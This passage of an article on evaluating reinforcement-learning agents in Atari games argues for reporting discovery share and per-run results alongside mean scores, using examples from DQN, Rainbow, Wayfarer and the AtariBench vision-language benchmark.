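| 6 to 10 | Never | 0 | 0 |

A paper could summarise these runs in several ways:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximum score | 5,000 |
| Mean score | 1,630 |
| Discovery share | 5 of 10 runs |
| Success after discovery | 65% |
| Success after discovery, with sticky actions | 42% |

The maximum would be the same if run 5 had succeeded once and every other run had always failed. The mean of 1,630 is too low for the three best agents and too high for the six worst. The discovery share shows that half the runs never found the reward, so better exploration could help a great deal. The success rate in the other half was 65%, so those agents still had something to learn.

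Run 2 accounts for 96 of the 115 successes lost when the success rate fell from 65% to 42%, so the fall is weak evidence that the agents in general depended on exact timing. Run 2 had the best score in the undisturbed game and had almost certainly memorised its route. The other four agents together lost only 8% of their successes. Run 5 found the reward just 15 million frames before the end of training, so its low success rate may reflect too little practice. Averaging can hide such differences even when researchers measure discovery and skill separately, so a table of individual runs is useful.

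### Showing the spread between runs

A full table becomes hard to read with more runs or more games, and graphs can replace it. In a game with one reward, the height of a run's learning curve after the agent discovers the reward depends on how reliably the agent earns it, and a later drop is a sign of forgetting.

Tanaka and Mahmood suggest plotting every run faintly and highlighting the three at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of average score over training. Each highlighted curve shows how one agent actually performed, unlike a curve of averages. This works with 100 runs on a graph, but Machado and colleagues point out that 60 games would need 60 graphs, which readers would struggle to compare.

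When a paper reports several summaries of a few runs, readers can sometimes work out how the runs were spread. Lintunen and Machado report a median of 5,108, an interquartile mean (IQM) of 4,327 and a mean of 4,187 for Wayfarer's five runs on Montezuma's Revenge. With five runs, the IQM is the average of the middle three, so those three add up to about 12,980. The median run scored 5,108 and the one above it scored at least as much, which leaves at most about 2,764 for the third. Three runs therefore scored 5,108 or more and two scored about 2,764 or less, so no run was close to the mean.

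The same method shows that Rainbow's mean of 40 on this game came from one run that averaged about 199 points and four that scored 0. In Venture, the IQN agent had a mean of 435, but three of its runs scored at least 692 and the other two scored no more than 31.

A confidence interval for the mean does not show this kind of split. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, if researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. Adding runs narrows the interval because the mean is estimated more precisely, but it doesn't make the scores more alike. If half of 100 runs score 5,000 and half score 0, the interval extends from about 2,000 to 3,000. With 10,000 runs split the same way, it would extend from about 2,450 to 2,550, and neither interval contains a score that any run achieved.

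Agarwal and colleagues recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs that score above each possible value:

share above score τ = number of runs with a score above τ / number of all runs

For a single sparse-reward game in which each agent either always or never earns 5,000 points, the profile is flat between 0 and 5,000, at a height equal to the discovery share. If agents succeed only some of the time, the profile slopes down or falls in steps. It crosses 50% at the median score, and the area under it is the mean if no score is negative.

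Researchers usually combine all games in one profile of human-normalized scores. This can reveal differences that a single aggregate hides. On 55 games, for example, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above any threshold over 200%, but fewer above lower thresholds. However, a combined profile can't show which games an agent failed in, and in a suite of 57 games, solving one more in every run raises the curve by less than 2 percentage points. As with the IQM, the profile should use scores from single runs, not averages for each game.

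Tanaka and Mahmood's own measure, the min-max IPR-90, expresses the spread in one game as a single number:

min-max IPR-90 = 100% × (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest score − lowest score)

The percentiles describe the middle 90% of runs. The highest and lowest scores are the limits of the task or, if these are unknown, the extremes seen in experiments. A lower number means the runs were more alike. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest 5% as a rough standard, which was the largest spread they found when they trained networks on ordinary image tasks.

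They applied the measure to the DQN and Rainbow runs described earlier, which covered the five Atari-5 games with sticky actions and random no-ops. These are averages over the games:

| Algorithm and period | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Min-max IPR-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, all of training | 11.1 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 17.4% |
| Rainbow, all of training | 48.8 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 14.3% |
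| DQN, last 500,000 steps | 8.2 | 20.9 | 31.8 | 23.6% |
| Rainbow, last 500,000 steps | 60.7 | 71.8 | 81.5 | 20.8% |

Rainbow's runs varied almost as much as DQN's. For both algorithms, the runs differed more at the end of training than over training as a whole, so longer training had not made them more similar.

None of these five games has sparse rewards, and the measure is less informative in games that do. If each agent either always or never earns the full reward, the min-max IPR-90 is 100% whenever between about 5% and 95% of runs find the reward. A reader can then tell that the runs split, but not how many succeeded. If fewer than 5% of runs find the reward, the measure is 0%, the same as for an algorithm that always succeeds. Tanaka and Mahmood had a similar problem when they compared algorithms on 48 robot-control tasks. They left 27 of the tasks out of their main comparison of spread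 because at least one algorithm failed there in nearly every run, and runs that all fail look very consistent.

### Area under the learning curve

The area under the learning curve, or the mean score over a whole run, rewards both early discovery and later reliability, so it can't distinguish between them. If a run finds its only reward after a fraction t of training and then succeeds at rate r,

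area = (1 − t) × r × v

while the score in the last part of training is r × v. Here are four invented algorithms with a reward of 5,000 points:

| What happens | Mean score over training | Mean score in the last 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All runs find the reward at 20% of training and then earn it in half their episodes | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Half the runs find it at 20% and then always earn it | 2,000 | 2,500 |
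| All runs find it at 60% and then always earn it | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| All runs find it at 10%, always earn it until 50% and then forget | 2,000 | 0 |

Reporting both numbers distinguishes late discovery and forgetting from the other cases. But the first two algorithms still look identical, and only the results of individual runs show that one of them fails completely half the time.

Lintunen and Machado report both for ten Atari games that are hard to explore or have long delays between actions and their rewards. Their main results use the last 10% of training. By that measure, Wayfarer roughly matched DreamerV3 overall, although DreamerV3 had the higher mean, partly because of an exceptional score in Beam Rider. By area, Wayfarer did about as well as DreamerV3 or better on every aggregate. Wayfarer must therefore have earned a larger share of its points early in training than DreamerV3 did.

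IQN and Rainbow swapped places between the ranking over training as a whole and the ranking at the end, so the choice of measure would have decided which looked better. But both rankings combine ten games, so an early lead could come from finding the key in Montezuma's Revenge sooner or from learning Pong faster. Readers can check this in the paper's graphs of individual runs. The rules also differed, since Wayfarer faced sticky actions and DQN, Rainbow and IQN did not.

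### A fixed time limit in AtariBench

A score can also mix ability with episode length. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 20 Atari games. The game pauses while the model chooses its next actions. The benchmark is meant to test how well a model follows moving objects, but under the usual rules, a cautious model that stays alive longer has more time to score, so its result also depends on its strategy.

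Fu and colleagues therefore gave every model 30 seconds of play and restarted the game immediately if it ended early. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the standard deviation of scores across episodes fell from 36.3 to 13.7 points in Demon Attack and from 106.6 to 86.6 in Phoenix. Lower scores explain some of the drop in Demon Attack, but the standard deviation relative to the mean fell by about a third in both games.

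Their evidence that strategy changed the scores is weaker. Under the old rules, they added a warning to the Phoenix instructions that avoiding bombs was the top priority. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score rose from 177.9 to 195.4, and 25 of its 100 reasoning samples focused on survival, up from 19. That 17.5-point gain is small, since single episodes vary by about 100 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's survival-focused samples instead fell from 34 to 16, while its score hardly changed.

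The fixed limit is sensible for comparing how well models react to what is on the screen, but it gives less credit for staying alive and would be a poor rule for sparse-reward games. In Private Eye, Lintunen and Machado estimate that an agent needs about 600 correct decisions to reach a gun, an important item, which takes 40 seconds with a frame skip of four. Reporting survival time and points per minute separately would keep both kinds of information. AtariBench mostly avoids games with sparse feedback and turns sticky actions off, so its scores measure neither discovery nor robustness to late button presses.

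### Costs and objections

The main objection to reporting discovery separately is that a small discovery share takes many runs to estimate. If the true share is d, the chance that five runs all fail is (1 − d)<sup>5</sup>. This is about 5% when d is 45%, so all five runs failing rules out only shares above about 45% at 95% confidence. Ten failures in a row lower that limit to 26%, but it takes 29 to bring it below 10% and 59 to bring it below 5%.

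Some common methods hide this uncertainty. A bootstrap confidence interval, for example, comes from repeatedly resampling the observed scores. If all five scores are 0, every resample contains only zeros, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

Agarwal and colleagues found that most papers use three to ten runs. They estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 games would take over 1,000 days on one GPU, which is about four days per run. At that rate, 29 runs on each of the seven sparse-reward games would take about 800 days. A research group could therefore get a useful estimate of discovery in the computing time of a standard comparison, but it would have to give up most of the other games.

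Researchers also have to decide what counts as discovery in each game. The first positive score works badly in Private Eye, where even random play earns some points. Rainbow's median there is 100 points, compared with 69,571 for the human reference, so it would count as having discovered the reward while missing nearly all of the game. Several milestones would be better, such as reaching the gun in Private Eye, or getting the first key, leaving the first room and completing the first level in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers should choose these before training, since otherwise they could pick the milestone that favours their own algorithm. Choosing them takes knowledge of the game, but that doesn't give the agent an unfair advantage if the milestones are used only for measurement.

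The mean score may be all that someone needs if they plan to train one agent and play one episode, because it equals the number of points they can expect. Separate measures of discovery and skill matter to people who can train several agents and keep the best, or who want to know what to improve. They can also ask for the results of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, and calculate whichever measure they need.
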